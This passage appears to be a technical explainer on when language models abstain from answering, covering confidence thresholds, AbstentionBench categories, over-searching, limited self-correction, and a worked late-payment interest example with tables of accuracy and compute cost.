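If a wrong answer costs three points, the threshold is 75%.

Models don't reliably follow an instruction to answer only above a stated level of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, given the prompt written for GPT-4o, declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. After the prompt was reworded, 13 of 20 versions made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

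Having low confidence in an answer is also different from recognising that a question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that the two need separate signals, so a single confidence threshold will miss some unanswerable questions. AbstentionBench, a benchmark described in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), includes six reasons a question may be unanswerable: missing context, an answer nobody knows, a false premise, subjectivity, ambiguity, and an answer that has changed since training. Plain refusal is unlikely to be the best response to all six. If the answer has changed, the model should search for the new one, and if the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user to clarify.

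According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench also showed that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. Search can have the same effect. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models answerable questions and an equal number of unanswerable ones, such as how many eggs tigers lay. With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell by about six points, to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3 3B; the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. The computation used per correct response doubled.

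Abstention is more useful when it leads to another action. On hard factual questions, Qwen3.5 9B got 5.0% right and gave 263 wrong answers. When Jin and colleagues told it to ask for any fact it didn't recall, wrong answers fell to 45, but accuracy also fell, to 2.0%. When the system answered those requests with passages from the relevant sources, accuracy rose to 60.0%. Supplying passages with every question raised it further, to 72.0%, because the model didn't always ask when it needed to.

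### Whether models can check their own answers

A model can't supply a missing fact by rereading its answer without new evidence, and adaptation can't supply one either. A model whose training data predates the new mayor will probably approve an answer that names the old one. But a model can check a calculation without new evidence, for example by dividing a product by one of its factors to see whether it gets the other.

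Models seldom improve their answers much by checking them without outside evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises research on the limits of this self-correction, including a finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose errors are deeper. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, one round of revision without feedback roughly doubled the number of tokens but raised the score by five points or more in only 7 of 96 comparisons.

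*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model with 1.5 billion weights to judge solutions made it much better at doing so. Without that training, adding the model's own checks to a majority vote changed scores by between −3.6 and +0.2 points.

External feedback makes more difference when it is available. On the reading test where Qwen3.5 9B had answered in full sentences, error feedback and retries fixed 76.9% of the failures that had produced a visible error and 1.3% of the others. Nearly all of these repairs corrected the format.

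### A worked case: interest at a new rate

Suppose a law sets the yearly interest on late payments, and the rate rose from 8% to 10% on 1 August 2026. A small business sends the line "INV 8400 | DUE 0109 | PD 1311 | INT?" to a model with a June 2026 training cutoff. The question combines an unfamiliar format, a missing fact (the new rate) and a calculation.

| Part | Likely mistake | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
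| Read the line | Taking 0109 as 9 January | Rewrite it in plain words. There is no 13th month, so 1311 is 13 November and the day comes first |
| Identify the law | Assuming the wrong country | Ask the user, because the line doesn't say |
| Find the rate | Using 8% from memory | Retrieve the official rate and check when it took effect |
| Work out the interest | Miscounting the days | Run a short program |

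The invoice was due on 1 September and paid 73 days late, so the interest is

8,400 × 0.10 × 73/365 = 168.

With the old rate, the result would be 134.40, which looks just as plausible. The system has to rewrite the line before searching, since a search for "INT?" is unlikely to find the law. If it can't find the current rate, it should report that instead of giving a figure.

Suppose that the system diagnoses the question correctly 90% of the time, retrieves the right rate 90% of the time and calculates correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the answer, the whole process succeeds with probability

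0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Almost one answer in four is wrong, even though each step looks fairly reliable. If the errors aren't independent, accuracy is between 75%, when no two errors fall on the same question, and 90%, when they overlap as much as possible.

The example now adds a check that catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones. We assume that one full attempt takes 1 unit of compute, one check takes 0.3 units, and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

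| What the system does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77% | 23% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Decline if the check fails | 73% | 5% | 22% | 1.30 |
| Try once more if the check fails | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.52 |
| Try once more, check again, then decline | 89% | 6% | 5% | 1.59 |

A check and one retry therefore raise accuracy by 13 points and use about 50% more computation. The gain is smaller if the retry tends to repeat the first mistake. If the retry corrects only 30% of the errors the check catches, accuracy is about 82%.

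An 80% detection rate is also optimistic unless the check uses evidence from outside the model. Rerunning the sum would confirm 134.40, because the arithmetic is correct for a rate of 8%. To catch the mistake, the check has to compare the rate with an official page and the date it took effect.
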